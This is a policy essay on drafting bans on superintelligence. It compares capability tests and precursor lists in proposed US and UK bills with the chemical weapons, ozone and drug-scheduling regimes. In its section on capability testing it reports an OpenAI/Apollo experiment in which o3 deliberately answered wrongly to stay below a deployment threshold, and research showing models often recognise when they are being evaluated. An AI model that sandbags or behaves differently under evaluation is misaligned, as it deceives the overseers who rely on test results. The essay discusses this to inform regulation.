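Since nobody can fully test a model before it exists, a developer may accidentally create a forbidden system. The law can deal with this by punishing recklessness, as the British bill does, but a jury then has to decide how predictable the capability was, and experts often disagree about that.

Even with a finished model, evaluators can't directly test the capabilities in these definitions, such as the ability to overthrow a government. Instead, they test parts of the task, such as finding a software flaw or planning a laboratory procedure, and infer the rest. They could overestimate a model that does well on every part but fails to combine them, or underestimate one that could reach the same end by a route they hadn't thought to test.

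Passing a test is also stronger evidence than failing one. A model that breaks into a well-secured test network without cheating clearly has that ability, but one that fails may have been given poor instructions or the wrong tools, and somebody else may get more out of it next month. The phrase "can easily be modified to exhibit", which appears in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the first Sanders–Casar summary, partly addresses this problem. But neither text specifies how easy the modification has to be, or for whom.

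A model may also fail on purpose. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published an example in which OpenAI's o3 model came across a document during a chemistry test. The document stated that OpenAI would not deploy models that scored above 50%, and o3 deliberately gave wrong answers to stay below that mark. The researchers had set up the situation to see whether this would happen, so the example doesn't show how often models do it. But a ban based on capability would create the same situation outside an experiment, because a high score would make the model illegal.

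A model can only behave differently in a test if it recognises that it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues measured how well models do this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. A model's score was how often it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use, so guessing would score 50%. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 83%, and the human baseline was 92%. A model's good behaviour in tests is less reassuring if it can recognise them, though it won't necessarily cheat.

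Evaluators also run out of hard questions. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems, in August 2024, when its GPT-4o model solved 33% of them. By November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 was solving 81%. As scores approach 100%, a benchmark can no longer distinguish a model that equals a good programmer from one that is far better. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the difference between equalling and exceeding human performance could decide whether a system is legal. New tests also take time to write. The AI Security Institute found that the length of cyber tasks models can complete was doubling every five months. If that continues, evaluators will need tasks about five times as long each year.

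Results go out of date as well, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, warns that an accurate finding may become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. It calls for findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop being true. It also describes four levels of assurance. Current practice reaches the lowest level at best. Auditors could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest level, which is not yet feasible.

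Two proposals partly address the risk that companies or models will game capability tests. ControlAI's text would let inspectors test any AI system without the company watching, and would forbid the company from keeping or copying the test's content, so that developers could not train a model to pass. The Hawley–Blumenthal programme would use blind evaluations where feasible, and its definition of "scheming behavior" includes a system hiding its true capabilities. Secret tests make it harder for a company to cheat, but they are less effective against a model that recognises an unfamiliar test from its style.

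The effect of weak tests depends on who has the burden of proof. In a criminal trial, prosecutors have to prove that the system has the forbidden capability, so weak tests help the developer. Under licensing, the developer has to show that the system lacks it, so weak tests give regulators a reason to refuse almost every license. ControlAI's text tries to avoid relying on any single test by letting regulations set test scores that count as evidence of a dangerous improvement, but not as conclusive evidence. A court could therefore convict despite a low score or acquit despite a high one. This makes the law harder to game, but a company can pass every official test and still not know whether its model is legal.

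### Banning the steps that lead there

Because capability is so hard to prove, most drafters keep the capability definition as a core prohibition but enforce it through precursors. These are inputs, skills or kinds of research that would come before a superintelligence.

MIRI's treaty requires everybody to assume that developers who exceed its limits without authorisation from its new international agency are trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore only have to show that a project broke a limit, for instance by measuring its training compute, and don't have to prove what the model can do or what its developers intended. The assumption applies even to a hospital that can prove it was training a model to read scans, although the agency could have authorised the project in advance.

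The draft also blocks some easy ways around the limits. Its definition of training includes fine-tuning and other later adjustments to a model. If a developer uses a shorter number format, inspectors count the operations in whichever of two ways gives the higher total. But its definition of frontier methods leaves out techniques that don't change the model's parameters, such as better prompting.

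The presumption makes the treaty far easier to enforce, but it does so by returning to a compute limit. Algorithmic progress erodes that limit as fast as any other compute limit, even if the treaty's definition of superintelligence lasts. Scher and colleagues, whose agreement also relies on training limits, accept that advances in AI capabilities or development methods would make the agreement less effective.

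The Sanders–Casar bill bases its ban on the traits of the system itself. According to Reason, it defines a precursor characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six. These include deceiving humans, automating AI research, hacking past restrictions, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, and modifying the system's own functions. A system with any one of the six would be illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy, even for use inside a company.

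With a list this strong, the definition of superintelligence hardly matters. If a system that can automate AI research is already illegal, prosecutors don't need to show that it beats people in most domains. The words "could lead to" are also very broad, since better memory and planning could lead to superintelligence too. That is a problem because a criminal law has to give people fair warning of what it forbids.

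ControlAI's text treats three kinds of precursor differently. Section 4 covers resources, which are measurable inputs essential to building superintelligence. The home secretary must list compute as a resource. The section defines compute as the capacity of AI chips and doesn't limit how much a training run may use. Suppliers that the home secretary designates must record who gets that capacity, how much they get and, if known, what it is for. Any supplier that suspects a crime must report it.

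Section 5 deals with skills, which are capabilities whose growth suggests that superintelligence is getting closer. The home secretary must list four:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful acts
- obtaining money or credit to buy infrastructure, staff or other resources
- developing high-risk technology, such as weapons

Here the bill does require independence, so a system that needs a person to direct the important steps does not count as having the skill. Having one of these skills is not itself an offence, but developers must take precautions against improving it, such as filtering their training data. Activities designed to improve it count as facilitating superintelligence, which carries a maximum sentence of life in prison.

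If a skill improves materially, the court presumes there was a substantial risk of developing superintelligence. To prove recklessness, prosecutors would still have to show that the developer ignored that risk or unreasonably chose to take it.

Section 6 deals with accelerants, research goals that would make superintelligence significantly more likely or feasible. The one compulsory entry is automated AI research and development, which ranges from choosing hypotheses to designing AI chips. Intentionally working towards it is a crime with the same maximum sentence. The ban applies only where an AI system has "material autonomy", so researchers could still use AI if a person had approved the work's goals and methods at each important stage.

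Section 5 concentrates on improvement, so it avoids outlawing today's models immediately, but it could severely restrict their successors. A company that trains a model to find security flaws so that hospitals can fix them is deliberately improving a listed skill, and good intentions are no defence under the bill. The section also restricts general progress, because a model that gets better at programming usually gets better at hacking. Section 13 requires developers to identify and manage abilities that are likely to carry over in this way.

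The text also doesn't make clear what counts as an improvement. It refers to a "meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity" and leaves the judgement to experts, but doesn't specify what they should measure the increase against. A new model begins training with no skills, so on a literal reading a small company would materially improve it even by reaching a level that competitors passed years ago. If experts compared it with the best existing model instead, the same project would be legal, but the standard would become looser each time someone illegally built a better model and got away with it.

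Precursor lists need regular updating, which a capability definition was supposed to make unnecessary. The British and American lists already differ. The American Sanders–Casar traits include deceiving humans and self-modification, while the four compulsory British skills leave out self-modification and cover deception only where it leads people into harmful acts. A model that lied to its testers about its abilities might therefore show a precursor under the American list but not the British one.

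Entries can also become too broad as ordinary businesses adopt AI. An AI agent that ran an online shop and used the profits to rent servers would have the skill of obtaining money for resources. If thousands of shops used such agents, the entry for that skill would cover ordinary systems, just as the American computer controls of the 1990s came to cover ordinary machines.

Supporters of precursor lists can reasonably reply that breaking into computers is the same skill however cheaply somebody trained the model, so an entry of this kind should last longer than a compute limit. Ministers could also add new entries by regulation, and the British bill's wording leaves room to ban ways of facilitating superintelligence that are not on its list. But if the skill that matters is missing from the list, prosecutors have to rely on section 3 and persuade a jury that the work risked producing a system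 able to defeat the army, the government, the intelligence services or the police.

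## How well have the chemical weapons schedules kept up?

The British superintelligence bill pairs a broad ban with lists that ministers could extend. The Chemical Weapons Convention has worked in a similar way since it took effect in 1997, and one of its lists fell badly behind. The treaty has 193 member states. Its agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), sends inspectors to chemical plants and laboratories.

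### One ban and three lists

The core prohibition depends on the definitions in Article II, which the OPCW publishes with the rest of the treaty. A toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill people or animals, incapacitate them for a time or harm them permanently through its action on life processes. That covers an enormous range of substances, since almost anything is poisonous in a large enough dose. The treaty then sorts them by purpose. A toxic chemical is a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention", and its type and quantity must also fit those purposes. This is the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes are:

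- peaceful activities such as industry, farming, research and medicine
- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on poisoning anybody
- law enforcement, including riot control

For example, a water company may keep tonnes of chlorine, but anybody who drops a cylinder of it on a town has used a chemical weapon. OPCW investigators concluded that the Syrian air force did this at Douma in 2018. The wording on type and quantity makes it possible to judge a government's purpose from what it holds. A laboratory that tests antidotes needs a few grams of nerve agent, so a government that has made ten tonnes will struggle to claim it was for that purpose.

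Chlorine is on none of the treaty's three lists, called Schedules. The OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals* states that the Schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They identify the chemicals that governments must routinely declare and open to inspection.

| Schedule | What it holds | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical weapons, close relatives of them and last-step ingredients, with little or no peaceful use | Sarin, VX, mustard gas, ricin |
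| 2 | Other dangerous chemicals and key ingredients that industry doesn't make in large commercial quantities | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and in making mustard gas |
| 3 | Past weapons, other dangerous chemicals and ingredients that industry may make in large quantities | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide |

Chemicals with more peaceful uses carry lighter reporting duties. UKNA's guidance for British companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), asks for an annual forecast for a Schedule 3 chemical only from sites that will make more than 30 tonnes of it. For Schedule 1 chemicals, the only laboratories exempt from reporting are those that make less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine, according to Costanzi and Koblentz's *Updating the CWC* (2020). States may make Schedule 1 chemicals only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection, and no state may hold more than a tonne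 of them in total.

Under the guidelines, the factors to consider in listing a chemical are whether it has been a weapon, how toxic it is, how closely it resembles chemicals already listed, and how much industry needs it. A chemical that meets the guidelines is not added to a Schedule automatically, because a government first has to propose it.

### How governments change a Schedule

The main text of the Chemical Weapons Convention is very hard to amend. Under Article XV, a third of the members must first support holding a special conference. A majority of all members must then vote for the amendment with none voting against, so any one member can block it. Every state that voted for the amendment must also ratify it before it takes effect.

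Paragraphs 4 and 5 of the same article set out a simpler procedure for technical and administrative changes to the annexes. All changes to the Schedules go this way:

1. A member state sends its proposal to the Director-General, who heads the OPCW and must promptly pass it to all members and to the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states.
2. Within 60 days of receiving the proposal, the Director-General evaluates its consequences.
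3. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Council recommends that members adopt or reject it.
4. Members then have 90 days to object. If nobody does, the recommendation becomes the decision.
5. If anybody objects, the Conference of the States Parties, the yearly meeting of all members, decides at its next session. It tries for consensus, but a two-thirds majority of those voting is enough.
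6. The Director-General notifies members of the result, and an approved change takes effect for all of them 180 days later, unless the Council recommends or the Conference chooses another period.

An objection can therefore delay a change but can't block it. No parliament has to ratify the change, and no member can opt out. Members have also used the two-thirds rule to pass a contested decision. In June 2018, they voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW name those responsible for chemical attacks, despite opposition from Russia, Syria and Iran, according to *Ban on chemical weapons is reinforced by today's crucial vote* (2018).

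Even when nobody objects, the procedure is slow. If the Council and the members use all their allotted time, a change takes 360 days (90 + 90 + 180), plus a few days for paperwork.

### Novichok

Soviet chemists began developing a new group of nerve agents, which became known as Novichoks, in the 1970s. Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked in the Soviet programme, told the press about the research in 1992, shortly before governments signed the Convention. Western governments also knew about the research by the 1990s but, according to Costanzi and Koblentz, left the agents out of the negotiations because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and advertising a new kind of poison to other countries. An AI annex that named dangerous training methods would carry the same risks.

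In 2008, Mirzayanov published a book that included chemical structures for the agents. The OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, a panel of independent experts, concluded that it had "insufficient peer reviewed scientific information" to assess them (OPCW, *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, 2012). Stefan Mogl, who chaired the board, confirmed that it was not recommending any change to the Schedules. He also pointed out that the treaty's definition already covered any chemical somebody might use as a weapon (Mogl, *Report of the Scientific Advisory Board on Developments in Science and Technology*, 2013).

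The board had some reason to be cautious. Kelle, who was an OPCW policy officer during the events that followed, explains in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) that publications disagreed about the structures, many of the molecules had no experimental data behind them, and nobody could independently confirm which ones the Soviet programme had studied. Still, peer-reviewed evidence was an almost impossible standard for a secret weapon, because the scientists who had made it could not publish and the governments with intelligence about it preferred to keep quiet. In any case, the board could only give advice.

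On 4 March 2018, an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter Yulia with a Novichok in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement. That June, Dawn Sturgess and Charlie Rowley found a discarded perfume bottle in nearby Amesbury. It contained the same poison, and Sturgess died.

In April, Guatemala raised the possibility of using Article XV, and Russia called on the Director-General to draft a change to the Schedules. But only a member state can start the procedure, and none did so until 16 October 2018, when the United States, Canada and the Netherlands jointly proposed adding two families of Novichoks to Schedule 1.

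Each family in their proposal is a template for a molecule with four variable positions, where a chemist could attach chains of up to ten carbon atoms. Kelle counted 880 options for each of two positions and 386,760 combinations for the other two, which makes about 300 billion molecules, excluding those with carbon rings. A template this broad prevents a weapons chemist from avoiding the list by adding one carbon atom. It may also cover some fairly harmless molecules, as Russia complained, but the board had found no commercial uses for any of the families it reviewed.

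Russia submitted a five-part counter-proposal on 29 November, according to the OPCW's *Changes to Schedule 1 of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019). Two parts were much narrower versions of the families in the joint proposal, and another was a single additional Novichok. Another was a group of carbamates, unrelated nerve poisons that the US Army had studied during the Cold War but never turned into weapons. The last was a group of chemicals that some publications had described as Novichoks, but the Director-General found that they did not meet the guidelines for Schedule 1.

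The Council recommended the joint proposal on 14 January 2019, 90 days after its submission. Russia distanced itself from the decision without opposing it. In February the Council rejected the Russian package, mainly because of its disputed last part. Russia objected to the joint proposal on 9 April, five days before it would have been approved automatically. Burundi objected to the rejection of Russia's package, so both proposals went to the Conference.

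Russia then suggested merging the two proposals. The sponsors of the joint proposal refused, and in September Russia dropped the disputed part of its own. On 27 November 2019, the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. The OPCW's *Technical Change to Schedule 1(A) of the Annex on Chemicals* (2019) contains the joint one. The Director-General notified members of the changes on 10 December, and the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of Adopted Changes to Schedule 1* (2019) lists 7 June 2020 as the date they took effect. These were the first changes to the Schedules since the treaty took effect in 1997.

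### Where the time went

| Counting from | Time until 7 June 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mirzayanov tells the press, 1992 | About 28 years |
| The treaty takes effect, April 1997 | 23 years |
| Mirzayanov's book gives chemical structures, 2008 | About 12 years |
| The advisory board reports that it can't assess the agents, October 2012 | 7 years 7 months |
| Salisbury attack, 4 March 2018 | 826 days |
| Joint proposal, 16 October 2018 | 600 days |
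| Conference decision, 27 November 2019 | 193 days |

The agents already existed when the treaty took effect, so Schedule 1 was incomplete from its first day and the update lag was 23 years. For most of that time, no government was willing to propose a change. A faster procedure would have made little difference, because the formal procedure took only 600 days, or about 7% of the total. An uncontested change would have taken 360 days, and the objections added roughly 240.

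A 600-day delay would matter more for AI. The Schedules could lag for decades and remain useful because the main chemical weapons changed so little; sarin, for example, dates from 1938. Suppose governments kept a limit on training compute in a similar annex. In the 600 days they took to correct it, the compute needed for a given capability would fall about sixfold if algorithmic progress were threefold a year, and about 44-fold if it were tenfold. Even an uncontested change would take long enough for a threefold fall at the slower rate, or a nearly tenfold fall at the faster one.

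### What the new list missed

The additions still left gaps. They included only one Novichok with a guanidine branch (a particular arrangement of nitrogen atoms), although Mirzayanov had described others. In April 2020, Costanzi and Koblentz recommended listing that chemical's whole family, as well as a related guanidine family that was missing altogether and several more groups of carbamates.

On 20 August 2020, 74 days after the new list took effect, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight in Siberia. OPCW tests found a Novichok that was not on the Schedules, although it combined features of two of the new entries. That description fits the family missing from the list. *Bringing “Novichok” nerve agents under control* (Alvira, 2022) reports that the Schedules still did not cover the agent in April 2022.

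The changes also added no precursors, the ingredients for making the agents. Mirzayanov had described Novichoks as suitable for binary weapons, which combine two ingredients shortly before use, so a government could stock the ingredients without possessing any of the newly listed poisons. The Australia Group, 42 countries that coordinate their export controls, added some precursors to its own list after Salisbury. That makes them harder to buy abroad but does not require anybody to declare them to the OPCW.

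Listing whole families of chemicals works better than listing single ones. An older, broadly worded entry in Schedule 2 already covered some of the Novichoks in Mirzayanov's book without naming them. But families are harder for non-chemists to use. A customs officer can look up a name in a table but needs training to decide whether a molecule fits a family's template. Costanzi and Koblentz have suggested a database that would make that decision automatically.

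Governments have also left a gap open when scientists had all the information they needed, so secrecy isn't the only reason for delay. Many nitrogen-based chemicals also exist as salts, which are about as toxic and often easier to store. Some Schedule 1 entries mention salts, but the entry for nitrogen mustards does not. In 1998 most members of the advisory board recommended treating these chemicals and their salts alike. Meetings of government experts declined to support this in 2000 and 2004, and the board repeated its advice in 2012. The consolidated text of 2019 still lists the nitrogen mustards without their salts.

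### The ban held, but inspections followed the list

The Salisbury poisoning was a forbidden use of a chemical weapon even though the poison was not on any Schedule. Russia denied carrying out the attack and did not claim that it was legal because the poison was unlisted. Independent laboratories working for the OPCW identified the chemical within about six weeks, so the missing entry didn't prevent an investigation afterwards.

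In its 2012 report, the board warned that during routine inspections, inspectors could not test for unlisted poisons on site and had to send samples to outside laboratories. The board called this a weakness in detecting any return of chemical weapons. Mogl added that restricting the inspectors' reference database to listed chemicals could keep them from recognising other potential weapons.

Listing the Novichoks made them subject to the reporting rules, but only from then on. Under the OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020), governments had until 2 October 2020 to declare work with the new chemicals planned for the following year. Reports on past work had to go back only to 7 June 2020, and sites that had closed before then did not have to be declared under the new entries. In April 2018, a month after Britain accused Russia of the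 Salisbury attack, Russia announced that it would demolish the Shikhany institute, where Soviet chemists had reportedly developed Novichoks.

The new entries did produce information. The 2024 edition of the OPCW's handbook of declared chemicals includes 84 from the newly listed groups, according to the *Handbook on Chemicals* page of NACWC, India's national authority for the treaty. Laboratories need small amounts of these chemicals to develop detectors and antidotes, so declaring one is not an admission of making weapons. Before 2020, the Schedule 1 rules did not require governments to report this work.

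It's much less clear that an earlier listing would have prevented the Salisbury attack. A government can leave a secret weapons programme out of its declarations, and Article III already required members to declare all their chemical weapons, including unlisted ones. Britain accused Russia of having broken that duty for years. Listing would have helped mainly by making a breach easier to prove. If inspectors find a large undeclared stock of a Schedule 1 chemical, they don't have to show what its owner intended. With an unlisted chemical, they have to argue about its purpose, and the owner can say it was for pesticide research.

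### A change made by interpretation

Members have also updated the ban without changing the Schedules, by agreeing on what counts as a permitted purpose. They did this for drugs such as fentanyl, which act on the central nervous system. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an aerosol of fentanyl-like drugs into a Moscow theatre where militants were holding hundreds of hostages. More than 120 hostages died, most of them from the gas. Because the treaty permits the use of toxic chemicals for law enforcement, a government could claim that developing such aerosols was legal.

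In its 2012 report, the advisory board rejected the term "non-lethal" for these chemicals. A drug that is safe when a doctor measures the dose can kill when it spreads unevenly through a room full of people of different ages and states of health. The board considered the technical discussion exhausted, but governments argued for another nine years.

On 1 December 2021, the Conference adopted the OPCW's *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021), which declares that using these chemicals as aerosols is inconsistent with the permitted purpose of law enforcement. Switzerland asked for a roll-call vote because consensus had failed (Switzerland, 2022). The vote was 85 to 10, according to Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*.

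The decision needed no ratification or 180-day wait, and it covers drugs that nobody has invented yet. Alexander Shulgin, Russia's envoy, objected that it did not specify which chemicals it banned, and that there were about 10,000 such substances with uses in medicine, farming and other fields, TASS reported. His objection is weakened by the fact that the decision restricts only a way of using the chemicals, so hospitals can keep their fentanyl. The lack of a list is still a practical problem, because governments have nothing new to declare and inspectors have nothing new to look for. The decision also covers only aerosolised use, so a drug delivered by dart would fall outside it.

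### Does AI have an equivalent of purpose?

The general purpose criterion has lasted because new chemistry does not make it obsolete. A similar rule would suit some dangers from AI. For example, a law against building AI systems to attack power grids would cover methods of attack its drafters did not foresee.

However, most supporters of a ban on superintelligence fear not only hostile developers but also a company that builds such a system to cure diseases or make money and then loses control of it. The closest chemical comparison is the disaster at Bhopal in 1984, when gas from an Indian pesticide plant killed thousands of people. Even if the Convention had existed then, it would not have made the plant illegal, because the plant's purpose was peaceful. For the same reason, an AI ban that copied the general purpose criterion would not cover the accident its supporters most want to prevent.

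Drafters could base a rule on what a developer was trying to build, whatever the motive, as ControlAI's text does for automated AI research. But such a rule would miss a developer who reached a dangerous capability while aiming at something else. Companies could also understate their aims, calling a project "automated AI research" in a pitch to investors and "a better coding assistant" in a letter to the regulator.

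The treaty's wording on types and quantities may be more useful, because it compares what someone has made with its stated purpose. An AI regulator could ask whether a system's abilities, autonomy and training compute fit its stated purpose. A hospital would struggle to justify training a model for reading scans to break into computers, and the regulator would not need to prove hostile intent.

This test would fail for a company whose stated purpose was to build a general assistant, since almost any ability fits that purpose. To make the test work, the law would need a closed list of permitted purposes for the most capable systems, as the Convention has for Schedule 1 chemicals. This list would also go out of date, and new, harmless uses of AI would stay illegal until somebody added them. Gaps in Schedule 1, by contrast, let new poisons escape routine inspection. Companies that wanted the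 new uses would have a strong reason to ask for an update, whereas for two decades no government wanted to propose adding the Novichoks to Schedule 1.

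## What do the lists of ozone-depleting chemicals and illegal drugs show?

Governments left the chemical weapons Schedules unchanged for more than 20 years. They update the lists of ozone-depleting chemicals and illegal drugs much more often. Companies have stopped making nearly all the listed ozone-depleting chemicals for ordinary use, but new drugs still reach the market faster than governments can list them.

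### How members change the ozone treaty

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once the standard gases in refrigerators and spray cans. They are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which protects people from ultraviolet light. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) originally covered five CFCs and three halons, gases used to put out fires. It required rich countries only to halve their use of the CFCs by the end of the century.

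Members can change the treaty in two ways. An adjustment alters the limits or dates for a chemical already on the list. An amendment makes a deeper change, usually by adding chemicals.

Adjustments are much easier. Under Article 2 of the *Montreal Protocol*, members must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. They must try for consensus first, but a two-thirds majority is enough if it includes most of the developing countries voting and most of the developed ones. The decision binds every member, even those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice goes out. The wording can be simple. In 1995, *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties* replaced "three point one" with "two point eight" in the limit on HCFCs, weaker ozone-depleting gases that industry was using instead of CFCs.

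An amendment binds only the countries that ratify it. After members adopted an adjustment and an amendment in London in 1990, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Decision of 12 December 1991* (1991) stated that "only the amendment needs to be approved".

Members have adjusted the Montreal Protocol at seven meetings (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*) and have adopted five amendments to it (UNEP Ozone Secretariat, *Amendments*).

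| Meeting | Main adjustments | Amendment |
|---|---|---|
| London, 1990 | End the original CFCs and halons by 2000 | Adds more CFCs and two solvents |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | End CFCs in rich countries by 1996 | Adds HCFCs and methyl bromide, a pesticide |
| Vienna, 1995 | Tighten the HCFC limit and set an end date for methyl bromide | None |
| Montreal, 1997 | Bring forward the end of methyl bromide | Requires licences for trade |
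| Beijing, 1999 | Cut the extra production allowed for developing countries' needs | Adds bromochloromethane and limits HCFC production |
| Montreal, 2007 | Bring forward the end of HCFCs by ten years | None |
| Kigali, 2016 | None | Adds HFCs, substitutes that spare the ozone layer but warm the climate |
| Quito, 2018 | Allow a few small remaining uses of HCFCs | None |

Members adopted both adjustments and an amendment at the Copenhagen meeting on 25 November 1992. The adjustments bound all members from 22 September 1993, ten months later, according to the *Handbook Montreal Protocol Ozone*. The amendment took effect after almost 19 months, and only for countries that had ratified it. Some countries take far longer to ratify an amendment. WMO, the UN's weather agency, reported that 164 of the treaty's 198 members had ratified the Kigali amendment by September 2025, nearly nine years after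 the Kigali meeting.

Even an adjustment usually takes at least a year from proposal to effect, about as long as an uncontested change to the chemical weapons Schedules. The ozone treaty's advantage is that members keep using the procedure, partly because Article 6 obliges them to assess the controls at least every four years. Before each assessment, they must convene expert panels, which have a year to report, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*. One panel covers the science of the atmosphere, another the effects on health and the environment, and a third the technology and economics of replacing the chemicals. The third panel matters a great deal in negotiations because governments are more willing to set an early deadline when engineers tell them industry can meet it.

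Major scientific assessments came out in 1989, 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2006, and members adopted adjustments the year after each one. That suggests the assessments helped, though other assessments led to no adjustment.

### What the ozone list achieved, and what it missed

By 2022, countries had phased out nearly 99% of the banned ozone-depleting substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). Levels of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen by about a third relative to levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. If current policies continue, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

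The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a worse measure, because it depends on the weather. WMO (2026) reported that the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. But NOAA (2026), the US agency for the oceans and atmosphere, ranked the 2026 hole as the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Paul Newman, a longtime leader of NASA's ozone research, estimated that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals were still at their 2000 peak.

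The treaty has had failures too. In 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11 had risen by about a quarter since 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. Other researchers used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace about half of the increase to eastern China, where manufacturers were using the gas to make insulating foam. Chinese authorities cracked down, and by 2019 emissions had fallen back. CFC-11 had been on the treaty's list since 1987, so the problem was foam makers breaking the law rather than a gap in the list.

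Scientists caught the undeclared producers of CFC-11 because the gas spreads through the whole atmosphere, so a few monitoring stations can reveal a hidden factory. That safeguard is weakening. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a World Meteorological Organization warning that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing.

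The treaty's exemption for ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, ingredients that a factory turns into something else, has done more lasting damage. Members thought the exemption was safe because experts estimated that only about 0.5% would leak and that use would decline. But *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) puts typical leakage at 3.6% and finds that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. It calculates that if leakage continues at this rate, ozone-destroying chlorine and bromine over the middle latitudes will return to their 1980 level in about 2073 instead of 2066.

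Some of the growth comes from replacing other chemicals that the same treaty restricts. Manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride, one of the solvents listed in 1990, to make substitutes for the HFCs that the Kigali Amendment limits. Susan Solomon, who co-wrote the study, called feedstocks "a bug in the system" in MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years*. Members probably can't remove the feedstock exemption by adjustment, because it is part of the treaty's definition of production. Drafters of an AI ban could make a similar mistake by exempting models that companies use only to train other models. The exemption might seem harmless at first, but such models could become common, and somebody could steal one.

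The list also leaves out some short-lived chemicals. Dichloromethane, a common solvent, breaks down in about six months, so negotiators expected little of it to reach the stratosphere. Industry's emissions of it have since grown substantially, and some of its chlorine does reach the stratosphere. Members would need an amendment to restrict dichloromethane, because an adjustment can't add a chemical to the list.

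### Four ways to ban a drug

Drug regulators have to deal with many more new chemicals. A "new psychoactive substance" is a recreational drug that the UN drug treaties do not yet control, though it may be as harmful as the drugs they do control. By August 2026, 155 countries and territories had reported 1,525 of these substances to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2026).

The count for each year keeps changing as reports come in. For 2024, UNODC (2025) counted 688 substances, 101 of them new to its records. The UN's latest World Drug Report raised those numbers to 755 and 118, according to Global Issues' *Global drug use reaches record high as increasingly potent synthetic drugs spread* (2026). The EU's drugs agency recorded 47 substances that were new to Europe in 2024, about half as many as in 2014 or 2015. Some drugs are never detected, so all these figures depend partly on how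 hard laboratories look.

The UN treaties of 1961 and 1971 list drugs individually. Experts at the World Health Organization review the evidence on a drug, and a commission of 53 countries votes on whether to control it. In March 2025 the commission added six substances, far fewer than the number of new drugs that had appeared the year before.

Laboratories first reported the opioid brorphine in 2019, but it didn't come under international control until 2022. UNODC estimates that a new substance stays on a national market for less than two years on average, so many disappear before a listing that slow takes effect. Listing brorphine seems to have reduced its use. The number of countries reporting it fell from four in 2021 to one in 2023, according to UNODC's *Emerging analogues of brorphine* (2025). But from 2024, laboratories began finding several of its close chemical relatives.

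*Emerging global synthetic opioid threats*, by the American forensic research centre CFSRE, suggests that controls on brorphine sped up the appearance of these relatives. That is plausible, but CFSRE also writes that they appeared about four years after the controls, which is a long time for sellers who can switch products within months. Laboratories had also obtained more of the reference samples they need to identify such drugs, so some of the apparent growth may come from better detection.

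In February 2018, the US Drug Enforcement Administration temporarily banned a whole family of chemicals, which it called "fentanyl-related substances". The order covered any molecule a chemist could make by changing fentanyl in one or more of five specified ways. Congress repeatedly extended the ban and made it permanent in 2025.

The ban seems to have worked against new variants. In 2021, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that law enforcement encounters with these substances had fallen by about 90% between 2016–17 and 2018–19. China, a major source, banned the same family in May 2019, so it is hard to know how much of the fall was due to the American order. Deaths involving synthetic opioids, mainly fentanyl itself, still rose from about 31,000 in 2018 to about 74,000 in 2022. Traffickers had less need for legal variants because Mexican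 criminal groups were making large amounts of ordinary fentanyl, which had been illegal all along.

Scientists also objected that a family ban covers molecules nobody has tested. Some may have no effect, and a few might block opioids and so help treat overdoses, but the ban makes them harder to study.

Sellers can also move to another family of drugs. *Emergence of orphine class of synthetic opioids*, by the Colombo Plan, an intergovernmental organisation that runs drug programmes in Asia, describes two such moves. China banned the fentanyls in 2019, and producers switched to nitazenes, another family of opioids. China banned all nitazenes from July 2025, and producers switched to orphines, the family that includes brorphine. UNODC also reports that detections of orphines increased after the nitazene ban.

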